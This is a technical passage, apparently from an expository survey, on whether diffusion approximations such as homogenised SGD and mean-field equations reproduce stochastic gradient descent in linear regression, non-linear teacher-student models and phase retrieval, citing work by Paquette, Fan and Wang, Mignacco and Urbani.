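Let the inputs x have d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a linear teacher label them without noise, so that y = xᵀθ⋆. A linear student minimises the squared loss ½(xᵀθ − y)², using one new example per step and the learning rate γ/d. The division by d compensates for the squared length of the inputs, which is about d. Write e = θ − θ⋆ for the student's distance from the teacher. One step of SGD gives

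e′ = e − (γ/d) x(xᵀe),

|e′|² = |e|² − (2γ/d)(xᵀe)² + (γ²/d²)|x|²(xᵀe)².

For Gaussian inputs, (xᵀe)² has mean |e|², and |x|²(xᵀe)² has mean (d + 2)|e|². Each step therefore multiplies the mean squared distance by

1 − 2γ/d + γ²(d + 2)/d².

The diffusion uses the covariance of the gradient noise. The gradient x(xᵀe) has mean e and covariance |e|²I + eeᵀ, whose trace is (d + 1)|e|². Over the time of one SGD step, the diffusion multiplies the mean squared distance by the exponential of −2γ/d + γ²(d + 1)/d². The exponent is SGD's relative change per step with d + 1 in place of d + 2.

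SGD converges in mean square when γ is below 2d/(d + 2), and the diffusion does so when γ is below 2d/(d + 1). At d = 1 these limits are 2/3 and 1, so at γ = 0.8 SGD diverges while the diffusion converges. At d = 1,000 the limits are 1.996 and 1.998.

The missing 1 is the squared mean step, which the diffusion also lacks in one dimension. The mean step points in one direction, towards the teacher, while the noise has a similar variance in each of the d directions. The squared mean step is therefore a third of the total at d = 1 but only 1/1,002 of it at d = 1,000. The mean steps still matter because they all point towards the teacher and add up over many updates.

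The noise also slows convergence. With γ = 1 and d = 1,000, SGD and the diffusion both have 36.8% of the initial squared distance left after 1,000 steps, whereas gradient flow has 13.5%. The learning rate of 0.001 is far below the curvature limit of 2, but it is half the noise limit.

The step is also large for the example that SGD has just drawn. It multiplies the prediction error on that example by about 1 − γ, so at γ = 1.5 the new prediction overshoots the label by about half the old error. But the parameters typically move by only about 5% of their distance from the teacher, so they do not overshoot the minimum.

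### Repeated passes and homogenised SGD

With a fixed dataset, SGD draws the same examples again and again. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, analysed this case for batches of one example. Rescale the inputs to a squared length of about 1, which turns the learning rate γ/d into γ, and measure time in epochs. Let rᵢ = xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ be the error on example i, let ℒ = ½Σᵢrᵢ² be the total training loss, and let H = Σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ be its Hessian. The noise covariance of the usual diffusion, per epoch, is then

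γ²[Σᵢ rᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ − (1/n)∇ℒ∇ℒᵀ].

This is hard to analyse because it depends on every individual error. Homogenised SGD replaces each rᵢ² with the average, 2ℒ/n, and drops the second term:

dθ = −γ∇ℒ dt + γ√((2/n)ℒ(θ)H) dW.

The current loss now determines the size of the noise, and the Hessian determines its shape. In the fresh-sample example, the corresponding equation has d where the usual diffusion has d + 1, so its limit on γ is exactly 2.

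Paquette and colleagues proved that SGD and homogenised SGD agree on quadratic functions of the parameters, such as the training loss or the expected squared error on new data. For a fixed γ and any fixed number of epochs, the difference very likely stays below a bound that shrinks as a power of d. The theorem requires n and d to grow together, each at most as a power of the other. The data must also resemble an unstructured random matrix, which rules out datasets where a few examples have an outsized influence on the fit.

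The earlier small-rate theorem does not cover this case. Paquette and colleagues point out that it guarantees an error of order γ only over a time of order 1/n epochs, which is a bounded number of steps. The new theorem's accuracy comes from a large number of parameters rather than a small learning rate. It shows that summaries such as the loss become indistinguishable, but it does not match individual paths, and they expect that no pairing of the two processes would keep the parameter vectors close.

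### Why reusing data creates memory

The training loss of homogenised SGD is nearly the same in every run when d is large. To calculate it, follow the noise that enters at time s. Along a direction of curvature λ, its variance is proportional to λ and to the loss at that time, Ψ(s). By time t the drift has reduced this variance by a factor of e^(−2γλ(t − s)). Adding up the contributions from all times and directions gives

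Ψ(t) = ℒ_flow(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s)Ψ(s) ds,

K(u) = (γ²/n) Σⱼ λⱼ² e^(−2γλⱼu),

where λⱼ are the eigenvalues of H and ℒ_flow(t) is the loss of gradient flow from the same start at time γt. Mathematicians call this a Volterra equation. It has memory because the present loss does not determine the future loss. An error in a steep direction will disappear quickly, while an equally costly error in a flat direction will linger, so the equation has to keep track of when the noise entered.

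In the fresh-sample example, every direction has the same curvature, so K is a single exponential and the equation reduces to exponential decay without memory. With a fixed dataset, the curvatures differ by chance. When there are four times as many examples as parameters, they range from about 0.25 to 2.25 times their common expected value, and the range narrows as the dataset grows. Fresh inputs whose coordinates have unequal variances would also produce memory, because their curvatures differ even in expectation.

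The loss stays bounded if the area under K is below 1, which means γ < 2n/tr(H), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. This noise limit for the high-dimensional problem equals 2 for inputs of length 1. If no parameters fit the data exactly, the training loss settles at its minimum divided by 1 − γ/2, which is twice the minimum at γ = 1 and ten times at γ = 1.8.

Paquette and colleagues tested the equations on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, which they passed through 2,000 random non-linear features before fitting a linear model. Single runs of SGD followed the predicted training loss and test error at several learning rates, although real images do not satisfy the idealised assumptions.

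These results concern the homogenised equation, a simplification of the usual diffusion. Nishiyama and Imaizumi started from the usual diffusion and used a different method, dynamical mean-field theory, which describes a large system through the behaviour of one typical coordinate. For linear regression with independent input coordinates, they arrived at the same equations for the training and test errors, so the usual diffusion also gives the right errors at a learning rate that does not vanish.

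### The same minimum as gradient flow

The diffusion also matches SGD at the end of training. In a companion paper, *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, the same four researchers (Paquette, Adlam and colleagues, 2022) showed that SGD's expected error on new data equals that of gradient flow plus a term that is never negative. The term comes from the noise and is proportional to the training loss over time. If gradient flow overfits, SGD overfits too. The extra error disappears when the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough, or when the model can fit every example exactly.

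A linear model with more parameters than examples has many exact fits. Every SGD update is a multiple of an input, and the drift and noise of both diffusions also stay within the span of the inputs. If SGD, both diffusions and gradient flow start from the same point, they all converge to the exact fit closest to it, so the noise does not affect which fit they reach.

SGD's speed depends on the average curvature, whereas the largest curvature limits full-batch methods, so SGD often needs fewer epochs when a few directions are much steeper than the rest. Paquette and colleagues warn that, when compute is limited, SGD may reach a lower test error than full-batch methods simply because it has trained faster.

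### Why the mean and covariance are enough

High dimension removes the squared mean step, but the diffusion also replaces the discrete noise of SGD with Gaussian noise. This replacement doesn't change the first two moments of the parameters, because the gradient of a squared loss with a linear model is linear in the parameters. Let M be the average of eeᵀ, where e is now the displacement from any fixed point, such as the minimum. Updating M requires the average of the squared step, which depends only on M and the mean of e because the squared step is quadratic in e. The equations for the mean and for M therefore form a closed system, and any noise with the same mean and covariance as SGD's gives the same solution. With a non-linear model, higher moments generally enter these equations, so the moments of the two processes can differ.

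Fan and Wang describe the same closure by following a single training example. In their high-dimensional limit, the number of times SGD has drawn the example follows a Poisson process, which counts random events that arrive at a constant average rate. In the diffusion, a Brownian motion with drift replaces this count. After one epoch with single-example batches, both have mean 1 and variance 1, but there is a 37% chance that SGD has never drawn the example and a 16% chance that the diffusion's "count" is negative. For a linear student with squared loss, this difference doesn't affect the overlap or the training and test errors, because their equations contain only the mean and variance of the count. The argument also allows labels from a non-linear teacher and penalties on the individual parameters.

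Quantities that are not quadratic can still differ between SGD and the diffusion. Fan and Wang simulated both with 8,000 examples, 10,000 parameters and a learning rate of 0.8. The squared length of the parameter vector, its overlap with the teacher and the training loss agreed closely, but the share of training examples with a prediction between −1 and 1 differed, as their equations predicted.

SGD and the diffusion need a linear model to match only when SGD reuses its data. Fan and Wang show that as the number of examples per parameter grows, the two approach the same equation for non-linear models too. With many examples per parameter, SGD rarely draws any example twice during learning, and the noise in each parameter is close to Gaussian because it is the sum of small contributions from many different examples.

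### Tails and rare events

Two processes with the same variance can differ greatly in how often they stray far from the minimum. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (Jiao and Keller-Ressel, 2024) studies these excursions for datasets that a linear model cannot fit exactly. The noise in homogenised SGD grows with the loss, so a run that has strayed receives stronger noise and may stray further. This produces heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an excursion falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

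They measure the heaviness by the tail index, the largest p for which the average of |θ|ᵖ stays finite in the long run. A smaller index means heavier tails. Without a penalty on the parameters, and with learning rate η, batch size B and sharpness S of the average loss, their upper bound is

1 + 2B/(ηS).

The lower bound is smaller by T/S − 1, where T is the sum of all the curvatures. It holds when η is below 2B/T. So larger learning rates and smaller batches make the tails heavier.

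To compare these bounds with SGD, Jiao and Keller-Ressel trained 1,000 times on each of three datasets and recorded the final position along the steepest direction. The bounds were 3.56 and 3.61 for synthetic data, 2.48 and 2.91 for small images of digits, and 2.70 and 3.06 for random features of those images. The observed tails lay roughly between the curves for the two bounds. However, 1,000 runs give little information about events rarer than one in a thousand.

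The three datasets are also far from the case where homogenised SGD is most accurate, in which curvature is spread evenly across directions. The gap between the bounds implies that a single direction carried about 95% of the total curvature in the synthetic data and at least 70% in the other two. When the curvature is the same in all directions, the tail index grows in proportion to d. With a learning rate of 1/d, single-example batches and d = 1,000, the bounds are 1,002 and 2,001, so large excursions are extremely rare.

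Homogenised SGD can have different tails from SGD. In the height example, with η = 0.5 and single-example batches, each SGD step moves θ halfway towards one person's height. Once θ lies between the smallest and largest heights in the sample, it stays in that range. The usual diffusion has constant noise here and settles into a Gaussian distribution. Homogenised SGD has a tail index of 5, because it drops the term that would keep its noise constant. The theorem on quadratic functions does not apply to this one-parameter problem, and even in high dimension it does not cover the probability of very rare excursions.

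On a loss with several minima, such excursions could determine which one a run reaches. The squared loss of a linear model has no separate basins, so a run that strays far is still drawn back towards the same minimum.

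## A non-linear teacher: SGD, the diffusion and gradient flow end at different minima

With a linear student, SGD and the diffusion have the same errors because only the mean and variance of the noise affect them, and the squared loss has a single valley. Neither condition holds in general for a non-linear student. Fan and Wang derived equations for SGD, the diffusion and gradient flow that cover non-linear students in high dimension. At learning rates that do not vanish, the three processes generally follow different paths. In one simulation, SGD ended at a minimum closer to the teacher than the one the diffusion reached.

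### Labels that depend on a few directions

In a multi-index model, the label depends on the input only through a few projections. A teacher with one projection could be y = sin(xᵀθ⋆) + ε, and one with two could be the small neural network y = tanh(xᵀθ₁⋆) + tanh(xᵀθ₂⋆) + ε. The student also predicts from a few projections of the input. The theory allows any fixed number of projections, but one is enough to see where SGD and the diffusion differ.

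Let ξ = xᵀθ be the student's projection of an example, w⋆ = xᵀθ⋆ the teacher's, and σ(ξ) the student's prediction. Write f(ξ) for the slope of the example's loss with respect to ξ. For the squared loss, f(ξ) = (σ(ξ) − y)σ′(ξ). One step of SGD with a single example is

θ′ = θ − ηf(ξ)x,

apart from a small term for any penalty on the parameters.

The number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together at a constant ratio. Each input has independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so its length is about 1, while a typical parameter has size 1. Take n = 8,000 and d = 10,000. With η = 1 and a slope of 1, each step changes each parameter by about 0.01, mostly at random. Over the 8,000 steps of an epoch, these random changes add up to about √8,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9. The systematic part of a step is much smaller but keeps its sign, so for a linear student it adds up over an epoch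 to about n/d = 0.8 times the parameter's distance from the teacher's.

The noise and the signal are therefore similar in size. With a tenth of the learning rate η and ten times as many epochs, the signal would stay the same, but the noise would be √10 times smaller. This is why SGD approaches gradient flow as η falls. For larger batches, Fan and Wang raise η in proportion to the batch size B. They let B grow as n^α for any α < 1, so the fraction of the data in each batch goes to zero as n grows.

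### One typical parameter and one typical example

Dynamical mean-field theory, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, tracks a few typical components of a large system and summarises the effect of the rest with averages that the solution must reproduce. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, proved that the method is exact in high dimension for discrete SGD when each batch contains a fixed fraction of the dataset. Fan and Wang extended this result to much smaller batches, including single examples.

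The typical components here are one parameter and one training example. When SGD trains on an example with slope f, the example's own projection changes by about −ηf, because its input has length 1. The projection of any other example changes by about ηf/√d, which is a hundred times smaller when d = 10,000. The other examples still matter because there are thousands of them, but their combined effect is close to Gaussian, while the example's effect on itself needs separate treatment.

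Measure time as τ, which is η times the number of epochs, so that gradient flow moves at the same speed for every η. For batches of one example, the typical projection then follows

ξ(τ) = w(τ) − ∫₀^τ R(τ, s) f(ξ(s)) dz(s).

Here w(τ) is a Gaussian process, roughly the projection the student would have if it had never trained on this example. The process z measures how much training the example has received, and f is evaluated at the value of ξ just before each update. The factor R(τ, s) is the fraction of an update at time s that remains at time τ, which starts at 1 and changes as later updates interfere. The integral therefore sums what remains of all earlier updates on the example.

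The typical parameter follows a companion equation. With a penalty of (λ/2)θ² per parameter, it is

θ(τ) = θ(0) − ∫₀^τ [λθ + (n/d)(Γθ + M(θ) − aθ⋆)] ds + √(n/d) u(τ).

The number Γ is the average of f′ over the examples, and aθ⋆ is the average pull towards the teacher. The term M(θ) depends on the parameter's past values, because earlier values influenced the examples that now act on it. The Gaussian process u is the noise, with the same covariance as a typical example's accumulated updates, ∫f dz.

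The two equations depend on each other. The covariance of the parameter over time determines w, and the parameter's response to a small push determines R. Averages over the typical example then determine Γ, M, a and the covariance of u. Fan and Wang solve the system by guessing these functions, simulating 10,000 copies of the typical example, recomputing the functions and repeating until they stop changing. Simulating SGD this way takes less computation than simulating the diffusion, because z changes only when SGD draws the example.

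The equations for SGD, the diffusion and gradient flow are identical except for z. In SGD, z is η times the same Poisson count of draws as in the linear case. In the diffusion, it is the matching Brownian motion with drift, and in gradient flow it is τ. The parameter noise u is Gaussian for both SGD and the diffusion, so the two differ only through the effect of each training example's own past draws.

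### What a second visit adds

This memory can change what a student learns. With a squared loss, the slope (σ(ξ) − y)σ′(ξ) at the first visit to an example is linear in the label y. If the student starts with no overlap with the teacher and y is uncorrelated with w⋆, the average pull towards the teacher is therefore zero. It stays zero in one-pass training, which uses each example only once.

When SGD reuses an example soon after the first visit, the slope is roughly f(ξ − ηf(ξ)), because the first visit has moved the projection. This expression can contain y², y³ and higher powers, which may correlate with w⋆ even if y does not. For example, if w⋆ is a standard Gaussian and y = w⋆³ − 3w⋆, the average of w⋆y is 0, but the average of w⋆y³ is 324. Fan and Wang use this effect to show that SGD with repeated examples acquires a non-zero overlap almost immediately if some power of the label correlates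 with w⋆ and the student is suitable.

The effect of memory weakens as the dataset grows. Fan and Wang simulated SGD with 4,000 parameters and between 0.5 and 20 examples per parameter. After equal numbers of updates, the overlap approached that of one-pass SGD as the number of examples rose.

### Jumps against Brownian motion

SGD with single-example batches draws a given example once per epoch on average, which is 1/η times per unit of τ. Each draw contributes η to z. Over one unit of τ, the change in z therefore has

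mean η × (1/η) = 1,

variance η² × (1/η) = η,

third cumulant η³ × (1/η) = η².

The third cumulant, the average cubed deviation from the mean, measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for Brownian motion but positive here, because most short intervals contain no draw and a few contain a large jump.

| Learning rate η | Draws per unit of τ | Variance, both | Third cumulant, SGD | Third cumulant, diffusion |
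|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

SGD and the diffusion also differ in direction. Every SGD draw moves an example's projection down the slope of its loss, although the step may overshoot. A Brownian increment over a short interval is negative almost as often as positive, and a negative increment moves the projection up the slope, as if undoing earlier training.

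A single example with loss ¼ξ⁴, whose slope is ξ³, shows how the third cumulant affects the average motion. With all other examples left out, SGD and the diffusion both start at ξ = 1 with η = 0.5, and the average of ξ initially falls at a rate of 1 in both. An SGD draw takes ξ from 1 to 0.5 and the slope from 1 to 0.125. At two draws per unit of τ, the average slope falls at a rate of 2 × 0.875 = 1.75, compared with 3 − 3η = 1.5 in the diffusion. A moment later, SGD therefore has a lower average slope, and its average position moves more slowly than the diffusion's.

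The difference of 0.25 is the third cumulant η². For a general loss, the average slope changes under SGD at the rate

(1/η)[f(ξ − ηf) − f(ξ)] = −f′f + (η/2)f″f² − (η²/6)f‴f³ + …

The diffusion keeps only the first two terms on the right. The two rates agree exactly when f is linear, as it is for a linear student with squared loss. With other losses, the parameters move according to averages over slopes, which depend on the shape of the noise. For a student with no initial overlap, the terms that the diffusion keeps contain the label only up to y³. If y, y² and y³ are all uncorrelated with w⋆, SGD can therefore initially pull the student towards the teacher when the diffusion does not.

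The expansion also shows why the diffusion can still be useful at moderate learning rates. The variance of the noise matters at order η, but its asymmetry, measured by the third cumulant, matters only at order η², so halving η halves the variance and divides the third cumulant by four.

Larger batches don't solve the problem if η grows in proportion to B, even though an average over many examples is closer to Gaussian. SGD still draws each example about once per epoch, and each draw still moves that example's projection by the same amount, (η/B)f. Fan and Wang proved that the limit is the same for all the batch sizes they allow, provided that η/B is the same and time is measured in τ. Their simulations with batches of n^(1/3) examples, about 20 for a dataset of 8,000, closely matched those with single examples. So in this limit SGD itself depends on η and B only through η/B, as the diffusion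 does by construction, even where the diffusion is wrong.

The Poisson process appears because SGD draws each batch independently of earlier ones. Many training programs instead go through the dataset in sequence, using every example once per epoch. Fan and Wang say their method extends to such schemes but usually gives more complicated equations.

### One example with three possible endings

A single training example can show how these differences lead to different minima. Suppose a student with prediction sin ξ has to fit the label 0.8 under the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear for larger ones. We ignore all other examples, so w stays at 0 and R at 1. The student fits the label exactly at ξ ≈ 0.93 and ξ ≈ 2.21. The loss has a low peak between these points, at π/2 ≈ 1.57, and a much higher one at −π/2.

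The slope at ξ = 0 is −0.8, so gradient flow starting there moves right and stops at the first fit, ξ = 0.93. With η = 3, the first SGD draw moves ξ from 0 to 2.4, past the first fit and over the low peak. The next two draws move it to 2.12 and 2.20, and it then converges to 2.21.

The diffusion cannot make this jump. Its noise is proportional to the slope, so the noise vanishes at 0.93 and at −π/2, and a path that starts between these points can't pass either of them. Such a path converges to 0.93 with a probability of about 92%, and otherwise to −π/2, where the loss is highest. But under SGD, every draw close to that peak roughly quadruples ξ's distance from it.

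In the full model, other examples keep changing w under both SGD and the diffusion, so the diffusion does not stay at a peak forever. The solution 2.21 is not better than 0.93 on this example's loss, but it could be better or worse on new data, depending on which is closer to the teacher's projection.

### Simulations with tanh and sine students

Fan and Wang simulated two non-linear students with 8,000 examples, 10,000 parameters, single-example batches and η = 3. Both students used the Huber loss and a penalty with λ = 0.1. For the first student, the labels were y = tanh(xᵀθ⋆ + ε) and the prediction was tanh ξ. For the second, the labels were y = sin(xᵀθ⋆) + ε and the prediction was sin ξ. The label noise ε was Gaussian with variance 0.1.

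They ran SGD and the diffusion for four epochs and averaged the results over ten trials. They then ran gradient flow from the final parameters until it converged, which removes the spread around a minimum.

With tanh, the squared length of the parameter vector and its overlap with the teacher differed clearly between SGD and the diffusion during the first four epochs. Under gradient flow, the values for the two processes came together again. Fan and Wang conclude that both processes had reached basins of minima with similar statistical properties and may have differed only in how they oscillated there.

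With sine, the difference remained after gradient flow had converged. SGD's solution had a larger overlap with the teacher and a shorter parameter vector θ. Fan and Wang measure overlap as m = θᵀθ⋆/d, without dividing by the length of θ. Because SGD's θ was shorter, its overlap would still be larger after that division.

These two quantities also determine which solution has the lower test error. Let q = |θ|²/d and ρ = |θ⋆|²/d. In high dimension, the projections of a new input are close to Gaussian, and the expected squared error on its noiseless label is

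1 − ½e^(−2q) − ½e^(−2ρ) − 2e^(−(q+ρ)/2) sinh m.

This error falls as m rises, and for positive m it rises with q. So by this measure SGD's minimum generalises better than the diffusion's. The length can change the error a good deal. If ρ = 1 and m = 0.5, the error is 0.48 at q = 1 but 0.26 at q = 0.5.

The number of ways to fit a label may explain why only the sine student ended at different minima. Each tanh label corresponds to exactly one value of ξ, whereas sin ξ = y has infinitely many solutions for any label y between −1 and 1. With more parameters than examples, the sine student can generally produce any combination of these solutions across the training set, so it has many separate families of exact fits. The penalty favours shorter solutions but need not remove the barriers between families. Jumps of up to 3 in an example's projection could well affect which family a run reaches.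 The simulations are consistent with this explanation, but Fan and Wang did not track individual examples across such barriers, and they leave open what causes the difference in generalisation.

The curvature limit does not affect these results. For the sine student, the sharpness of the average training loss is so small that the limit is above 3,000, a thousand times the learning rate. As in linear regression, SGD overshoots only on the example it has just drawn. A linear student with squared loss would diverge at η = 3, since its noise limit is about 2. The Huber loss and the bounded slopes of tanh and sine prevent divergence by limiting the size of each jump.

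Fan and Wang also varied the learning rate for the tanh student. At η = 0.5, the diffusion's overlap accurately approximated SGD's. The gap was larger at η = 1.25 and larger still at 2.5, and both processes approached gradient flow as η fell. They ran the sine student only at η = 3, so it is unclear at what learning rate the minima begin to differ, or whether SGD always reaches the better one.

### What the theorem covers

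Fan and Wang's theorem covers training over any fixed number of epochs as n and d go to infinity. At any finite set of times, the distributions of the parameters and of the student's projections on the training examples converge to those of the typical parameter and the typical example. The training loss and the overlap therefore follow predictable curves, as does the test error when the inputs are Gaussian.

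In this limit, as in linear regression, SGD runs with different batches have almost the same overlap and errors. A gap between SGD and the diffusion is therefore a systematic difference between typical runs. In the one-dimensional examples, the two processes could instead differ in how often they reached each minimum.

The theorem requires the slope f to be twice continuously differentiable with bounded derivatives. This excludes the Huber loss, whose second derivative jumps where the loss changes from quadratic to linear. The predicted curves still reproduced the gap between SGD and the diffusion in the simulations. A slightly smoothed Huber loss would meet the condition.

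The theorem fixes the number of epochs before n and d grow, so it does not cover training until convergence. The evidence for different minima comes from the sine simulation, which used gradient flow only to finish the runs of SGD and the diffusion, not to train from the original starting point. Gradient flow on its own would plausibly reach a third minimum, since its equation gives it a different path from the other two, but the tanh case shows that different paths can lead to statistically similar minima. Fan and Wang also leave open whether SGD typically reaches zero training loss when a student has many more parameters than it needs.

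### When the diffusion's predictions match SGD

Nishiyama and Imaizumi independently derived an equivalent set of equations for the diffusion. For non-linear students, they proved the equations only up to a time limit, which they roughly estimate to be proportional to (n/d)² and to 1/(η/B)². Doubling the learning rate at a fixed batch size therefore divides this limit by four. They believe the equations hold for longer and that the limit comes from the proof. Their result has no time limit for linear students or for gradient flow.

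They expect the diffusion to approximate SGD well when η/B is small, though they do not claim an exact match. They tested this with logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes from a linear projection. The training set had 2,048 examples with 1,024 coordinates each, and the teacher assigned the classes by the sign of xᵀθ⋆ plus a little noise. They trained the student by SGD with batches of 10, ten times at each of several learning rates, and compared the share of misclassified examples with the share predicted by the diffusion's equations. The predictions agreed well with SGD on training and test data at every learning rate. The comparison was partly heuristic, because the sign function is not smooth enough for their theorem.

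Logistic regression is non-linear, so this agreement goes beyond the linear case, but several features of the test made agreement easier. The logistic loss is smooth and its slope changes gradually with ξ, which keeps the higher-order terms small unless the jumps are large. There were two examples per parameter, compared with 0.8 in Fan and Wang's simulations, so earlier visits to the same example had less influence. The misclassification rate also does not depend on the length of the parameter vector, one of the two quantities that differed in the sine simulation. Most importantly, the logistic loss with a quadratic penalty is convex and has a single minimum, so SGD and the diffusion could not reach different minima.

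## Phase retrieval: how batch noise and step size decide whether the signal is found

The sine student could fit its labels in many ways, and SGD ended closer to the teacher than the diffusion did. In phase retrieval with enough data, only the teacher and its mirror image fit the labels, so training fails if it ends at any other minimum. Simulations show that batch noise can determine whether training finds the teacher, even when the steps are too small to overshoot.

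### Projections without signs

Detectors in optics often record the intensity of light but not its phase, and phase retrieval is the task of reconstructing a signal from such incomplete measurements. In the real-valued version, the label is the size of a projection without its sign, y = |xᵀθ⋆|, and the teacher's parameters θ⋆ are the signal. Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, trained a student on such labels by minimising the sum of the losses

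¼((xᵀθ)² − y²)².

They scaled the inputs so that a typical projection has size 1, and after each step they rescaled the student to the teacher's length.

For an example with y = 1, this loss is the double well ¼(ξ² − 1)², where ξ = xᵀθ is the student's projection. The student can fit the example with ξ = 1 or ξ = −1, but to switch between them, ξ has to cross the peak at 0. With more examples than parameters, the student can't set the signs independently, and it can get stuck with a set of wrong signs. One example per parameter is enough in principle to determine the signal up to its overall sign. Approximate message passing, an algorithm designed for problems of this kind, needs about 1.13. Gradient descent from a random start needed about 6 in earlier simulations of similar size.

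Because student and teacher have the same length, the overlap m = θᵀθ⋆/d determines the test error. The expected squared error on a new label is

2 − (4/π)[√(1 − m²) + m arcsin m],

which falls from 0.73 at m = 0 to 0 at m = 1. At m = 0.2 it is still 0.70.

Gradient descent can reach a high overlap with the signal and still fail to find it. Mignacco and colleagues ran it many times on one dataset with two examples per parameter. Every run that started at an overlap of 0.8 found the signal. Some runs that started lower reached 0.8 and then got stuck, while others that started below 0.6 succeeded.

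### Batches that change slowly

The main comparison used 1,000 parameters, 3,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting overlap of 0.2. It covered gradient descent and two kinds of SGD whose batches contained half the examples on average (b = 0.5). Ordinary SGD drew a new batch at every step. In persistent SGD, an example outside the batch joins it with probability η/τ at each step, and an example inside leaves with probability (1 − b)η/(bτ). If each step advances time by η, the persistence time τ is the average time an example spends outside the batch. With τ = 1, examples stayed in or out for 100 steps on average, compared with two steps in ordinary SGD. Both kinds of SGD divided the batch gradient by b, so that its average equalled the full gradient.

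| Method | Runs that found the signal within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9% |
| Ordinary SGD | 30% |
| Persistent SGD | 99% |

Each percentage comes from 500 runs, each with its own dataset. Gradient descent alternated between long plateaus and sudden jumps, so some of its unfinished runs might have succeeded later. The percentages therefore partly reflect how quickly the runs succeeded.

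Persistent batches let us study noise separately from step size. In one unit of time, ordinary SGD draws 1/η independent batches, and the total weight an example receives has mean 1 and variance η(1 − b)/b, which is 0.01 here. As η goes to zero, this variance vanishes and SGD becomes gradient flow. In persistent SGD, successive batches are nearly the same, so their deviations add up instead of cancelling. Over long periods the variance grows by about 2(1 − b)τ per unit of time, which is 1 here and does not depend on η. Lowering η in persistent SGD therefore removes the overshooting but leaves the noise. When Mignacco and colleagues lowered η from 0.01 to 0.0001, the learning curves of ordinary SGD merged with those of gradient descent, while persistent SGD approached a different limit.

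They call this limit "stochastic gradient flow". Nishiyama and Imaizumi use the same name for the diffusion approximation, but the two processes are different. In the limit of persistent SGD, examples switch on and off at random times, so the noise at one moment is correlated with the noise shortly before, unlike Brownian noise. Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the usual diffusion limit ill-defined because it sends the learning rate to zero in the drift but keeps it finite in the noise. This objection does not apply when the diffusion is used as an approximation at a fixed learning rate, as in the small-rate theorems.

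Overshooting on single examples can't explain the gain from ordinary SGD either. Drawing an example moves its projection from ξ to about ξ[1 − (η/b)(ξ² − y²)]. The sign changes only if ξ² exceeds y² + b/η, which is y² + 50 here, while ξ typically has size 1. The increase from 9% to 30% must therefore come from many small random changes. The diffusion might well reproduce this increase, but Mignacco and colleagues did not simulate the diffusion.

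They did simulate Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to the full gradient at a fixed strength called the temperature. It worked best at an intermediate temperature, and they had to switch the noise off near the end so that the student could converge. The noise in SGD and its diffusion approximation vanishes at the signal, because the student fits every example there, so the Langevin runs can't replace runs of the diffusion approximation.

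Persistent SGD worked best with a moderate amount of noise. When τ was too short, runs got stuck near the signal, as in gradient descent. When τ was too long, the first batch hardly changed until time τ, which delayed recovery. The best batches contained a substantial fraction of the dataset, but well short of all of it.

Persistent SGD also had the advantage from random starts. With 2.5 examples per parameter, its median run found the signal at all four sizes tested, from 100 to 2,500 parameters. The median run of gradient descent stopped at a plateau, where its overlap with the signal fell as the number of parameters grew.

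### A signal-recovery problem with a computable limit

These simulations do not settle what happens when the number of parameters goes to infinity. Urbani (2024) explains in *Statistical physics of complex systems* that the results still depend strongly on size at the sizes a computer can handle, and that the mean-field equations for phase retrieval are too hard to solve over long times.

Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, therefore changed the measurements. In their model, each label is

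y = (1/d) Σ_{i<j} J_ij θ⋆_i θ⋆_j,

where every example has its own matrix J of independent Gaussian numbers. Reversing the sign of θ⋆ again leaves all labels unchanged, and poor minima again trap gradient descent when data are scarce. But the mean-field equations are now easy enough to solve over long times, for ordinary SGD at a finite learning rate.

Kamali and Urbani used η = 0.1 and a starting overlap of 0.0001. For each batch fraction b, they calculated how long the student took to get close to the signal. This time grew as they reduced the number of examples per parameter, and they fitted a power law to estimate the number at which it becomes infinite. This number is the recovery threshold, below which the method no longer finds the signal.

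| Batch fraction b | Recovery threshold | Noise variance η(1 − b)/b | Step per drawn example η/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient descent) | 2.28 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.26 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.9 | 1 |

With b = 0.1, SGD needs about a fifth fewer examples than gradient descent. The difference between 2.26 and 2.28 is too small to mean much, since both are extrapolations. The speed-up is more certain because it comes directly from the solved equations.

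Close to the threshold, training has two stages. The student first reaches a state almost unrelated to the signal. Much later, this state becomes unstable and the student moves to the signal. Under gradient descent, the student moves more and more slowly during the first stage, as in a glass that hardens with age. Batch noise prevents this slowdown and holds the student in a steadily fluctuating state. Kamali and Urbani do not yet have a theory of how that state determines the threshold.

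Persistent SGD separates noise from step size, but Kamali and Urbani's comparison of SGD with gradient descent does not. SGD divides the gradient by b, so each example in a smaller batch gets a larger step. At the start of training with b = 0.1, drawing an example once changes its prediction by roughly its whole error, whereas the example's contribution to a gradient descent step changes it by only a tenth as much. The diffusion would have the same noise variance as SGD but not these jumps. Running it at b = 0.1 would show how much of the lower threshold depends on the jumps, but Kamali and Urbani did not test it.

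The jumps could also matter in phase retrieval if the steps were larger. For a single example with y = 1 and a step of 0.8 per draw, SGD moves the projection from 1.6 to −0.40 in one step. This takes it past a peak that, as with the sine student, the diffusion can't cross without the influence of other examples. We can't use Fan and Wang's theorem to determine how much this matters in a full dataset, because it requires the slope of the loss to have bounded derivatives, and the slope here is cubic.

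### Fresh samples and the critical learning rate

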